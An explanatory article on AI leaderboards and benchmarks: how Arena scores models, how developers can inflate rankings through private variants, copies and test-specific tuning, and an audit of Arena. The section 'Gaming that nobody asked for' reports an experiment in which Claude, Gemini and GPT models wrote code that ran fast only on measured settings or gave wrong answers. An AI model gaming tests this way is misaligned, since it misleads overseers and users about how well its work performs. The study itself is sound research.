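# AI leaderboard rankings and real usefulness: how commercial and open-weight developers compete for each

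## Rankings, usefulness and how developers earn money

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by score. Developers quote their rankings when they launch a model, journalists use the tables to report who is ahead, and companies consult them when choosing what to buy. Developers also compete for people who will use their models for real work and pay for them. A more capable model tends to do better in both competitions, so much of the effort serves both. But a developer can also train a model on questions that resemble a famous test without making it any better at a customer's bookkeeping. Developers earn money in different ways, and some give their models away, so they may also divide their effort between rankings and usefulness differently.

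### How the public rankings work

The best-known ranking based on votes is run by Arena, a company and website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. Visitors write their own questions, so developers have no fixed list to memorize. But the votes record which answer people preferred when they read it, and that answer may be wrong or may not prove useful later.

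Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for rating competitors from paired contests. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The lead in points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. For example, a model that wins 58% of its votes against another has odds of 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38. The logarithm of that is 0.14, so the lead is about 56 points. The base of 10 comes from the formula in the site's launch post, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*. Only differences between scores are meaningful. As Arena notes, the multiplication by 400 and the 1,000 points that the site adds to every score are cosmetic, and they put the numbers in the range familiar from chess.

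The site first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjust after every game and give recent games more weight, so they suit players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that started the site, explains that the site changed its method because most models stay the same after release and it has the full record of votes. The new method finds the one set of scores that makes all those votes most likely, whatever their order, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The group warned, however, that a developer can change a model running on its own servers without notice. When the group scored the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 separately, their scores differed by 49 points.

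The method also depends on three assumptions, listed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025): that nothing biases which contests get recorded, that preferences are consistent (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and that a chain of contests links every model to every other. If one of these fails, the formula still produces a score, but it may be misleading.

Small gaps between ranks deserve less attention than they get. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the release of its ranking code, includes a worked example with models from 2025. The first-place model led the tenth by 63 points, which means the formula predicts it would win about 59% of the votes in a direct contest. The models in fourth to seventh place were within five points of one another, so any contest among them would be close to a coin toss. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank,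 which gives the best and worst positions that the statistical uncertainty allows. Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and it earns income by selling evaluations to developers and other companies.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone, including developers, can read. Outsiders can rerun it cheaply and check the answer key. Its weakness is contamination, which means that test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because people copy test questions around the web and developers train on web text. Benchmark-specific tuning is more deliberate, and raises a model's score on a test more than its ability on similar tasks it has not seen.

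Composite indices average several tests into one number. The most widely quoted comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). One test, a set of simulated business projects that run over several weeks, supplies 15% of the score, and another 15% comes from making changes to open-source software. These weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and that judgment changes. In June 2026, the company replaced and reweighted tests to favor agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, so a model's rank could change even if the model did not (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that developers have a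 much clearer idea of how to raise a score than anyone has of how to build a test that is worth doing well on.

Private benchmarks withhold some or all of their questions from developers. The Artificial Analysis index combines public and private tests. Its test on long PDF documents uses 100 published tasks, while its office automation test uses 657 unpublished ones. Keeping questions secret makes them harder to memorize, but outsiders then have to trust the tester that the questions are sound. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a model on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there. Developers can also build practice tasks of the same type without seeing the questions.

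### What a model is worth in use

Deployed value is what a model is worth to the people who use it for their own work. It has no single measure, and each of the usual proxies reflects only part of it.

Usage is the easiest to count. Platforms that pass requests on to many models can publish each model's share of usage, normally measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Heavy usage shows that people keep coming back, but useful and wasted text count the same. Spending is a closer measure of value because buyers have to give up money for the model, but it also reflects prices, existing contracts and habit. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suggests that if progress in coding agents leveled off, much of the leading companies' business revenue could come to depend on customer relationships and inertia rather than better models. Both measures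 can miss the benefit to a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, since it may pay the developer nothing and appear in no platform's traffic.

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to give a model a job that somebody would pay for and have a judge decide whether the result is good enough. Somebody still has to choose the jobs, and a pass or fail grade gives little information about how much checking a real customer would have to do.

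These measures do not always match rankings or each other. Lambert gives the example of Google's Gemini 3, which had outstanding benchmark scores but, in his view, hardly mattered where people were using agents for work. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (October 2026), he describes a different mismatch, in which freely downloadable Western models are adopted far more than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. Users may have noticed weaknesses in the Chinese models that the scores miss. But companies may equally be avoiding Chinese suppliers for legal or political reasons, in which case adoption is the misleading measure rather than the scores.

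### Who releases weights and who pays

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

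Most developers of open-weight models are companies that want to make money, though people often contrast "open-weight" developers with "commercial" ones. "Open-weight" describes how a developer distributes a model and "commercial" describes why, so a developer can be both.

| Developer | Does it release weights? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Businesses and individuals, through usage fees and subscriptions |
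| OpenAI | Not for its main models; yes for the gpt-oss models of 2025 | Subscribers, businesses paying usage fees, investors |
| Google | Not for Gemini; yes for the smaller Gemma models | Advertisers, cloud customers, subscribers |
| Meta, in the Llama years (2023–2025) | Yes | Advertisers on its social networks |
| Meta, since April 2026 | Not for its strongest models; yes for some weaker ones | Still mainly advertisers |
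| Alibaba | Yes, for much of the Qwen family | Shoppers and merchants on its sites, cloud customers |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Businesses paying usage fees; its founder's hedge fund financed the start |
| Moonshot | Yes | Mostly businesses and developers paying usage fees; investors |
| Cohere | Yes, with limits on commercial use | Business customers, investors |

Some rows of the table are better supported than others. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as developers of proprietary models, though OpenAI's gpt-oss is an exception. The entries on weights for Google and Cohere are from 2025, when Singh and colleagues classed Google's Gemini as proprietary and its Gemma, along with Cohere's Command and Aya models, as open-weight. DeepSeek has kept releasing weights, and Willison, a programmer who blogs about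 AI, noted a new model in its V4 family in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek publishes little about its income.

Meta has two rows because it moved from open to closed models and then partly back. Its Llama models made it the most prominent American supplier of open weights. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. By August Meta was promising open weights again, and on October 15 it released an 816-billion-parameter open-weight model, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Days earlier it had unveiled a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work,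 said that for security and performance reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Lambert explains that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate license from Meta before it builds the new open-weight model into its products.

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is the clearest exception to the simple contrast between open-weight and commercial developers. It released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on July 27, 2026 (Willison, 2026). Yet the Chinese business-news item *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that more than 70% of Moonshot's revenue comes from its API, the paid connection through which other companies' software calls its models. It also reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $300 million in mid-June. Moonshot's sources of revenue are therefore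 more like Anthropic's than Meta's.

Two things complicate that likeness. First, Moonshot was raising money at the time at a valuation of $31.5 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual revenue. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) shows how quickly the valuation had climbed. Investors who pay that much are relying on a forecast, and a high rank is one of the few public signs they can check it against. Second, customers who like an open-weight model can rent it from a hosting company that runs the same weights and collects the fees, so serving users well does not automatically bring the developer income. Moonshot responded by rewriting its license. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT reports that a company selling access to K3 must negotiate its own agreement once its total revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. It also reports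 that Moonshot has asked for up to 30% of revenue in some of these deals, and that Alibaba is preparing similar terms for its next large Qwen model. If such terms hold, developers will receive part of what users pay other hosts.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that developers who depend on repeat customers gain less from raising a model's score without making it more useful. A firm that pays monthly for a coding assistant finds out fairly soon whether it works, and can cancel, so this kind of tuning brings a burst of trials followed by cancellations. A developer that mainly needs attention, investment or downloads gains more from a high rank and loses less when the product disappoints, because much of its reward comes around launch day from people who have read the ranking but not yet used the model.

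Lambert has published the closest statement of this view. He says he presumes that the leading Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading closed American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind. In the same passage, he rejects as naive the idea that the Chinese models owe their standing to overfitting, meaning tuning so close to the tests that the skill does not carry over. The two groups he compares differ in nationality and open weights as well as source of income, whereas the hypothesis concerns income alone. Moonshot is therefore an especially important case, because it has both open weights and paying customers.

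The rival hypothesis is that every developer tunes its models for whichever ranking its buyers read. A developer selling to consumers would care about Arena, and one selling to engineering departments would care about coding tests. Having paying customers would change which ranking a developer tunes for, but wouldn't remove the temptation to tune. Closed developers with large revenues certainly take part, since in early 2025 Singh and colleagues found Google as well as Meta privately trying out several models on Arena.

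Much of what developers visibly do fits both accounts. Lambert observes that the leading closed companies are spending enormous sums to improve at coding and command-line tasks. Customers pay for those skills and the Artificial Analysis index weights them heavily, so the spending could be meant to win customers or to raise rankings. A better test is to compare how models with similar public scores perform on unseen questions and paid work. If serving customers limits how much developers tune for rankings, performance should drop more for developers who depend on attention. If every developer tunes for the ranking its buyers follow, the drops should be about the same size, and developers should differ mainly in which ranking overstates their models' abilities.

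Even a clear difference in the drops could have more than one cause. Developers now train models in simulated task environments that score each attempt automatically. Lambert reports that a few leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, and that the developers following them, often Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. A developer that buys later would do well on established tests and worse on new types of work because its models had trained on older tasks, whether or not it cared about its rank.

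## What theory predicts when rank brings rewards

The two hypotheses differ on what a developer gains by tuning a model for a ranking. Economists studied the underlying problem long before language models existed. They asked how people divide their effort when others can measure only part of their work.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard answer in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for the others, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, encourages them to drill for the test and neglect whatever it misses. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the measured task heavily. AI developers face a similar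 choice between raising a score that everyone can see and improving usefulness, which is hard to measure. But no single employer can weaken the reward for rank, because it comes from many buyers, investors and journalists acting separately.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) helps explain why those people consider rank at all. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, so they look at education. In Spence's model, employers can learn from an applicant's education even if it taught the applicant nothing, as long as education costs productive people less. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one 1, and a unit of education costs them 0.5 and 1 respectively. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while an unproductive worker would have to spend 1.5.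 Only productive workers get the education, so employers are right to treat it as a sign of productivity. If a unit cost everyone 0.5, both groups would get the education and employers would learn nothing from it.

A high rank is evidence of a strong model as long as developers with strong models can reach it more easily than developers with weak ones. Tuning for a specific benchmark weakens that evidence because it makes a high rank easier to reach with a weak model.

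### A two-task example

Suppose a developer has one unit of effort. It puts a share t into tuning for a test and the rest into general improvement. General improvement raises both the score and repeat use, while tuning raises only the score. Both have diminishing returns, represented here by square roots:

rank score = √(1 − t) + √t

repeat use = √(1 − t)

payoff = a × rank score + b × repeat use

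The number a is what the developer earns from its standing in the ranking, and b is what it earns from people who keep using the model. The payoff is highest when

t = a² / (a² + (a + b)²)

| a/b | Share of effort spent on tuning | Rank score | Repeat use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only repeat use pays) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 6% | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.40 | 0.80 |
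| No limit (only rank pays) | 50% | 1.41 | 0.71 |

All five developers have the same budget and skill, yet the ranking puts them in the reverse order of their models' usefulness. Even the developer that earns nothing from repeat use spends half its effort on general improvement, because that raises its score too. This is only an illustration, since other curves would give different percentages, and a and b are not known for any real company.

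In the example, the two hypotheses differ on how paying customers affect a and b. Under the first, paying customers raise b relative to a, so tuning falls. Under the rival hypothesis, they also raise a, because new customers choose from rankings. If a and b rise together, the split stays the same. Open weights lower b when hosting companies collect the fees, and a company about to raise money may care little about later income.

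### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also raise its score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Some of the best version's lead over the others will be luck. Arena allows private tests of this kind, and Meta had 27 variants on the site before it released Llama 4.

Arena normally tests a public model until it has 3,000 votes, according to the policy LMArena (2025) published that May. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of the win rate (the typical size of the chance error) is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about seven points of Arena score, so the standard error of the score is about 6 points.

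Now suppose a developer enters 27 identical variants. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, two standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will look about 13 points better than it is. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 10 points with ten to about 14 with fifty. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant would halve it.

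Fresh votes also shrink the bias, because a variant that was lucky once has no special chance of being lucky again. If Arena pooled the original 3,000 votes with 3,000 new ones, the expected overstatement would fall from 13 points to about 6. If it threw the original votes away, the bias would disappear. Under the 2025 policy, if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena marks the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. If the earlier votes still counted at that stage, about 8 of the 13 points would remain.

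Singh and colleagues' simulation gave far larger gains, though their paper is inconsistent about the size. Its summary of findings reports about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but its description of the simulation reports about 50 points from 20. Arena disputed both the method and the result, and its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points calculated above. Ties may explain some of the difference, since counting them as half a win makes scores less noisy.

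The disagreement is mostly about what to count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note of Arena's objections, points out that the simulated gain depends on how widely the simulated variants were spread, which the researchers chose. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points between them, and a gain of 100 points from 10 requires about 65. At 3,000 votes, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences in strength between variants, which Singh and colleagues' mathematical description allows for.

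Arena does not regard the selection of a better variant as a bias, and considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair reply as far as the votes go, because a variant that voters really prefer would keep its lead however many new votes were collected. But a customer's work may benefit less from that variant than its lead suggests. If appeal to voters and usefulness to customers had a correlation of 0.5 across a developer's variants, picking the most appealing of 20 would gain, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations of appeal but only about 0.9 of usefulness, and no usefulness if the two were uncorrelated.

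Singh and colleagues also worried about fairness. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several private entries, while the stronger family's developer had only one public entry. Arena replied that it lets any developer test as many variants as its system can handle.

In a small experiment on LMArena itself, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open-weight model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, luck alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about one time in four. LMArena was therefore right that the scores were statistically indistinguishable, but four other models still ranked between the copies. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059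 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Identical models would rarely end up 38 points apart, so the versions probably did differ in their appeal to voters. However, the researchers say they were showing the extremes of the scores they obtained, so the gap is weaker evidence of a real difference than it looks.

Luck also inflates top scores on ordinary benchmarks, even when nobody tests variants in private. When many models compete on a limited set of questions, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this "winner's curse" inflates the top score. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks from a benchmark, found the winner on each set, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then adjusted for the smaller number of tasks.

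On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first with a score of 79.2%. Researchers estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that score. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The test could not reliably rank the 13 models in the leading group. Keeping the tasks secret does not reduce the inflation from luck. Adding tasks does, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many.

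### Entering copies of the same model

Developers can also use the best-of-N strategy without private testing, by publicly entering several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when this benefits the developer. In the paper's theoretical model, each developer wants to be first on one or more rankings, such as those for all models, open-weight models or models below a certain price, and values some of these rankings more than others. Voters are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which is a generous assumption for Arena.

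An extra copy of a model has two effects. It is a "lottery ticket" because it receives its own votes and could come first by luck. It is also a "new competitor" because its contests change the other models' estimated scores, which may or may not help the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that the first effect outweighs the second when there are enough models and enough votes, provided that the copied model has a real chance of coming first and its developer is not already sure to win. In their simplest example, n developers have equally good models, so each has a 1/n chance of first place. If one developer enters k copies, its chance rises to k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, five copies raise the chance from 10% to 36%.

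To estimate the practical effect, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as true and simulated the votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. The gains were largest in specialized rankings such as coding, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average and many scores were close together. Copying helped developers in the crowded middle of a table more than the leaders, who gained little because a model that never falls below third can climb at most two places.

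The new-competitor effect may be larger on real sites than in this theory. Hays and colleagues show that it shrinks as votes and models accumulate. But *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that adding ten copies of the model that most helped a given competitor usually moved that competitor one to seven places, and moved one from 19th to 4th. One possible reason is that real voters don't follow the formula. If a model does unusually well against one rival, extra copies of that rival will raise the model's score however many votes there are.

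Hays and colleagues propose a fix called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires developers to rank their own models when they enter them. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model that its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, ranks copy A above copy B, and the votes give A 1,210 points and B 1,225. The site lowers B to 1,210. If B had scored below A, it would have kept its own score. Either way, the developer's best score is A's, as if it had entered A alone. The second copy doesn't help because the developer has to choose between them before the voting. In the simulations, copying under this rule gained almost nothing, and the rankings were also more accurate unless developers were very bad at ranking their own models.

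The repair has a weakness that matters for companies that release some models' weights and withhold others. Suppose a developer has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and cannot lead the overall ranking but could come first among open-weight models. If it honestly ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model will lower the open-weight one too, so the developer has a reason to reverse the order. Applying the cap separately within each ranking removes this incentive. A harder problem is that models arrive over time, so a developer could enter copies one after another, placing each new one above the last, until one did well.

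### Training for the test

Luck can raise a score only so far, but a developer can also raise it by training on material that resembles the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the others respond. The benchmark's designer chooses how to run the evaluation, then the developers compete simultaneously. Each developer has a model whose underlying quality is unknown, and can inflate its score by spending resources on improvements specific to the benchmark. How much tuning takes place in this game therefore depends partly on the design of the test.

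In the two-task example, changing the test could reduce tuning as much as changing how a developer earns its money. If a designer halved what tuning adds to a score, a developer that earns nothing from repeat use would cut the share of its effort that goes to tuning from 50% to 20%. A developer that values rank and repeat use equally would put that same 20% into tuning under the old test.

A designer can choose how to combine results from many datasets into a single ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compared several rules by how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model first. They treated the datasets as voters and training on a dataset as bribing a voter. They used two well-known collections, MMLU (57 subjects, with results for 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, with results for 4,507 models). They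 took each model in turn as the one its developer wanted to promote.

| Rule for combining results | Datasets needed on MMLU (median) | Datasets needed on BIG-Bench Hard (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Average share of rivals beaten | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

An average score is easier to rig than a ranking based on the share of rivals beaten, because a very large gain on a few datasets can make up for mediocre results elsewhere. When only the share of rivals beaten counts, a model that has already won on a dataset gets no credit for winning by more. The Artificial Analysis index is also an average, though its private tests are harder to train on.

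These figures describe the typical model in each table, including many that start far behind. A developer already close to first place would usually need fewer datasets. The calculation also assumes that training on a dataset puts the model first on it and changes nothing else, but the effect might be smaller or might spill over to similar datasets. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets is computationally hard in the worst case when models are ranked by counting the rivals they beat. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because a developer needs only a set that works and that it can afford.

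### Whether competition makes models alike

If every developer tunes for the same ranking, their models might develop the same strengths and weaknesses. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyzed this as a contest over several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Each developer chooses how much to invest in each capability. Its payoff is its average chance of beating its rivals, with a fixed weight on each capability, minus the cost of investing. Developers differ in how well they turn investment into capability. The researchers looked for equilibria, sets of choices in which no developer would want to change its own choice alone.

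Raman and colleagues prove that a stable outcome of this kind exists if returns on investment diminish strongly enough. Otherwise there may be none. In one of their examples, returns do not diminish and a small lead is worth a lot compared with its cost. At least one of the two developers then always has a reason to change its investment.

If an equilibrium exists, developers with identical methods have one in which they all invest the same way and build models with the same profile. If their methods are only similar, their models will be similar too, as long as small differences in method don't cause large changes in strategy. Developers with different advantages may specialize instead. In one worked example, two capabilities count equally, and each of two developers is four times as productive as its rival in a different one. In equilibrium, each invests only in its own strength. Further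 investment there would return 1/18 per unit, equal to its cost, while investment in the weaker capability would return only 1/36.

But developers that use different methods can still produce similar models when a ranking heavily weights one capability. In another example, the ranking puts 65% of its weight on one capability. Because both developers aim at that capability, their models end up with almost identical profiles, even though they invest in entirely different inputs.

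Models can also become equally good overall while keeping different strengths. Raman and colleagues show that this happens if returns diminish for the leaders while developers that lag in some capability can still improve there. Arena's records fit that description. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models narrowed by 53%. Among 12 developers with enough releases to study, those that trailed the leader by 10 more points in a category tended to improve about 5 points more in that category at their next release. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove rankings caused the pattern.

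They also found some clusters of developers with similar strengths. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak at coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models formed a different cluster, stronger at following instructions and handling long queries. This is very little evidence that a developer's source of income shapes its models' strengths, even though Google and Meta both earn their money mainly from advertising to the general public. There are only two pairs of companies, and the average similarity between developers was almost the same as in randomly shuffled data.

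### Where revenue enters

Most of this theory leaves out how developers earn money. In Hays and colleagues' model, developers are rewarded for coming first. In Raman and colleagues' model, they are rewarded for winning contests, minus their costs. Gordienko and colleagues count the datasets needed for first place without considering what first place is worth. In these models, a company funded by subscriptions and one funded by investors would behave identically if they had the same abilities and valued winning equally. Raman and colleagues also give every developer the same weights on capabilities, so their model cannot represent the rival hypothesis that developers follow different rankings because their buyers do.

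*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a revenue model. In it, platforms choose which AI model to offer and compete for users with different needs. A platform's payoff depends on how many users it attracts and how well its model serves them. One example has two equally large groups of users. Model 1 scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80. Model 2 has a much higher average, about 0.83 against 0.63, so a ranking by average score would put it first. But when one platform offers model 2, the other does best by offering model 1, because that wins all of group A, which is half the market.

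This gives a reason to expect that developers who depend on sales will sometimes give up rank to serve a particular group well. But the users in this market choose by the quality they will actually get and never rely on a misleading ranking, so nobody gains by inflating one. A model that tests the two hypotheses in theory would need both buyers who choose from rankings at first and buyers who leave when the product disappoints. The two-task example reduces all of that to the ratio a/b, and only evidence can show how the ratio differs between companies.

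### Gaming that nobody asked for

The theories of strategy above assume that somebody decides to chase the ranking. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found that an automated search can produce a similar result without that decision. He had three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up small programs for graphics chips. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the system measured its speed on a few settings and kept it if it beat the previous best. Nobody told the models to exploit the test, and the instructions required code that also worked for other settings. Afterward, Gallego ran the winning program once on a setting he had kept out of the search.

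Fifty-three searches improved speed by at least 5% on the measured settings. In 16 of them (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the withheld setting. Two of these failures were harmless because the hardware was already at its limit there. In nine others, the program had become fast only under the measured conditions. One of Claude's programs ran about eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower on the withheld one. One of Gemini's programs became 36 times as fast but then gave wrong answers.

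Some of this was visible in the models' explanations. Claude described the fast route in its program as "the benchmark case". But in another task, Claude's winning program ran at a third of the original speed on the withheld setting, and that setting never appeared in its reasoning over ten rounds. The search had simply kept what scored well. The 30% figure leaves out some gaming. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the withheld setting, and four winning programs passed because they contained code written specially for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, that code disappeared.

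He also gives a mathematical reason to expect such results. Even if a developer learns only whether each new version beat the old one, each answer reveals a little about the particular test cases. After k answers from a test with N cases, the score can exceed true performance by an amount that grows with √(k/N), so the possible gap is largest when a long search uses a small test.

The experiment covered a narrow kind of programming on one type of computer, and 70% of the improvements carried over. But developers also choose between versions of their language models by comparing scores, often many times before a release. Even a company with demanding customers and no interest in its rank could select a model that is better at its tests than at its customers' work. It can guard against this by checking the final choice on tasks it didn't use to make the selection. Paying customers also provide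 such a check, but only after the launch.

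## Audits of the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a good place to look for the behavior the theory predicts, because outsiders can study many of its votes and spot some unreleased models. Singh and colleagues combined about 2 million votes on 243 public models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the votes came from data Arena had released. The researchers also crawled the site in early 2025, collecting about 5,800 contests and finding unreleased models among them. In addition, they analyzed 197,000 questions that visitors had put to Cohere's models on Arena.

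Eight of the audit's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard they were auditing. The project began after they noticed in late 2024 that Aya Expanse, one of Cohere's open-weight models, seemed to appear in fewer contests than closed models did. They asked Arena about it that November and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants at once. The authors disclose all this, but their recommendations would help Cohere, and outsiders can't rerun the parts of the study that rely on Cohere's own data. Arena also had a stake. It raised $100 million in May 2025, soon after the audit appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

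Arena, then called LMArena, answered most of the findings point by point. The two sides disagreed less on several of them than it first seemed.

### Private variants

Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, more than from any other developer. Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for questions about images. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. Cohere had four, all of which it entered for the study. The researchers concluded that Arena had an unstated policy of letting a few favored companies test many variants and publish only the best.

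LMArena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and applied to every developer. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, including image models, two to three times as many as for companies like OpenAI and xAI.

Arena is right that private testing was not a secret. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not. A university group could have learned from the rules that it was allowed to test an unreleased model and still not have guessed that Meta was testing 27. LMArena's older rules page, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now contains the sentence about multiple variants, but it also mentions deadlines in June and July 2025, so it doesn't show what the rules were before the audit. Probably every developer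 had the same permission, but only some knew how much testing it allowed.

The variant counts are only weak evidence that companies with repeat customers care less about rank, because a count taken over three months mostly reflects which companies were about to launch a model. Meta, which made its money from advertising and gave its models away, tested far more variants than anyone else, but it was about to launch Llama 4. OpenAI, which depends much more on subscribers, tested only about three to five, according to Arena's comparison.

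Google and OpenAI competed for first place on the Arena leaderboard in November 2024. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took it on the 14th, a new version of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a company is unlikely to top the table twice in about a week unless it is testing several variants in parallel. This is a reasonable inference about Google, but not proof. They later found 10 variants that Google had tested privately, only one of which was a version of Gemma, its open-weight family. The rest were closed models, mostly versions of Gemini.

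The two sides also disagreed about two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that finished 17 points apart. The researchers had not told Arena that the copies were identical, and they submitted only two to avoid using up volunteers' votes. LMArena complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which a later version of the paper includes. Chance can easily explain the gap, so the test doesn't show that a developer gains much by entering the same model twice.

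### Who receives the votes and questions

A developer whose model appears in a contest can learn what people ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues therefore measured each developer's share of Arena's data by how often its models appeared in contests. By this measure, Google had received about 19.2% of the data and OpenAI about 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

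LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its contests, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The researchers had used licenses to separate "fully open-source" models from open-weight ones, and the 8.8% covers only the first group. Together, the two groups make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The shares are easier to judge alongside the number of models in each group. The averages below assume that the 119 models outside the two open groups were all closed.

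| Type of model | Number of models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

A typical closed model thus received about 1.4 times as much data as a typical open-weight one, a much smaller advantage than the comparison between two companies and 83 models suggests. A developer's size seems to matter more than whether its models are open. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, and Meta was an open-weight developer at the time. The leading academic and nonprofit labs together received about 0.9%.

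Part of the gap comes from how often Arena shows each model. The researchers found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

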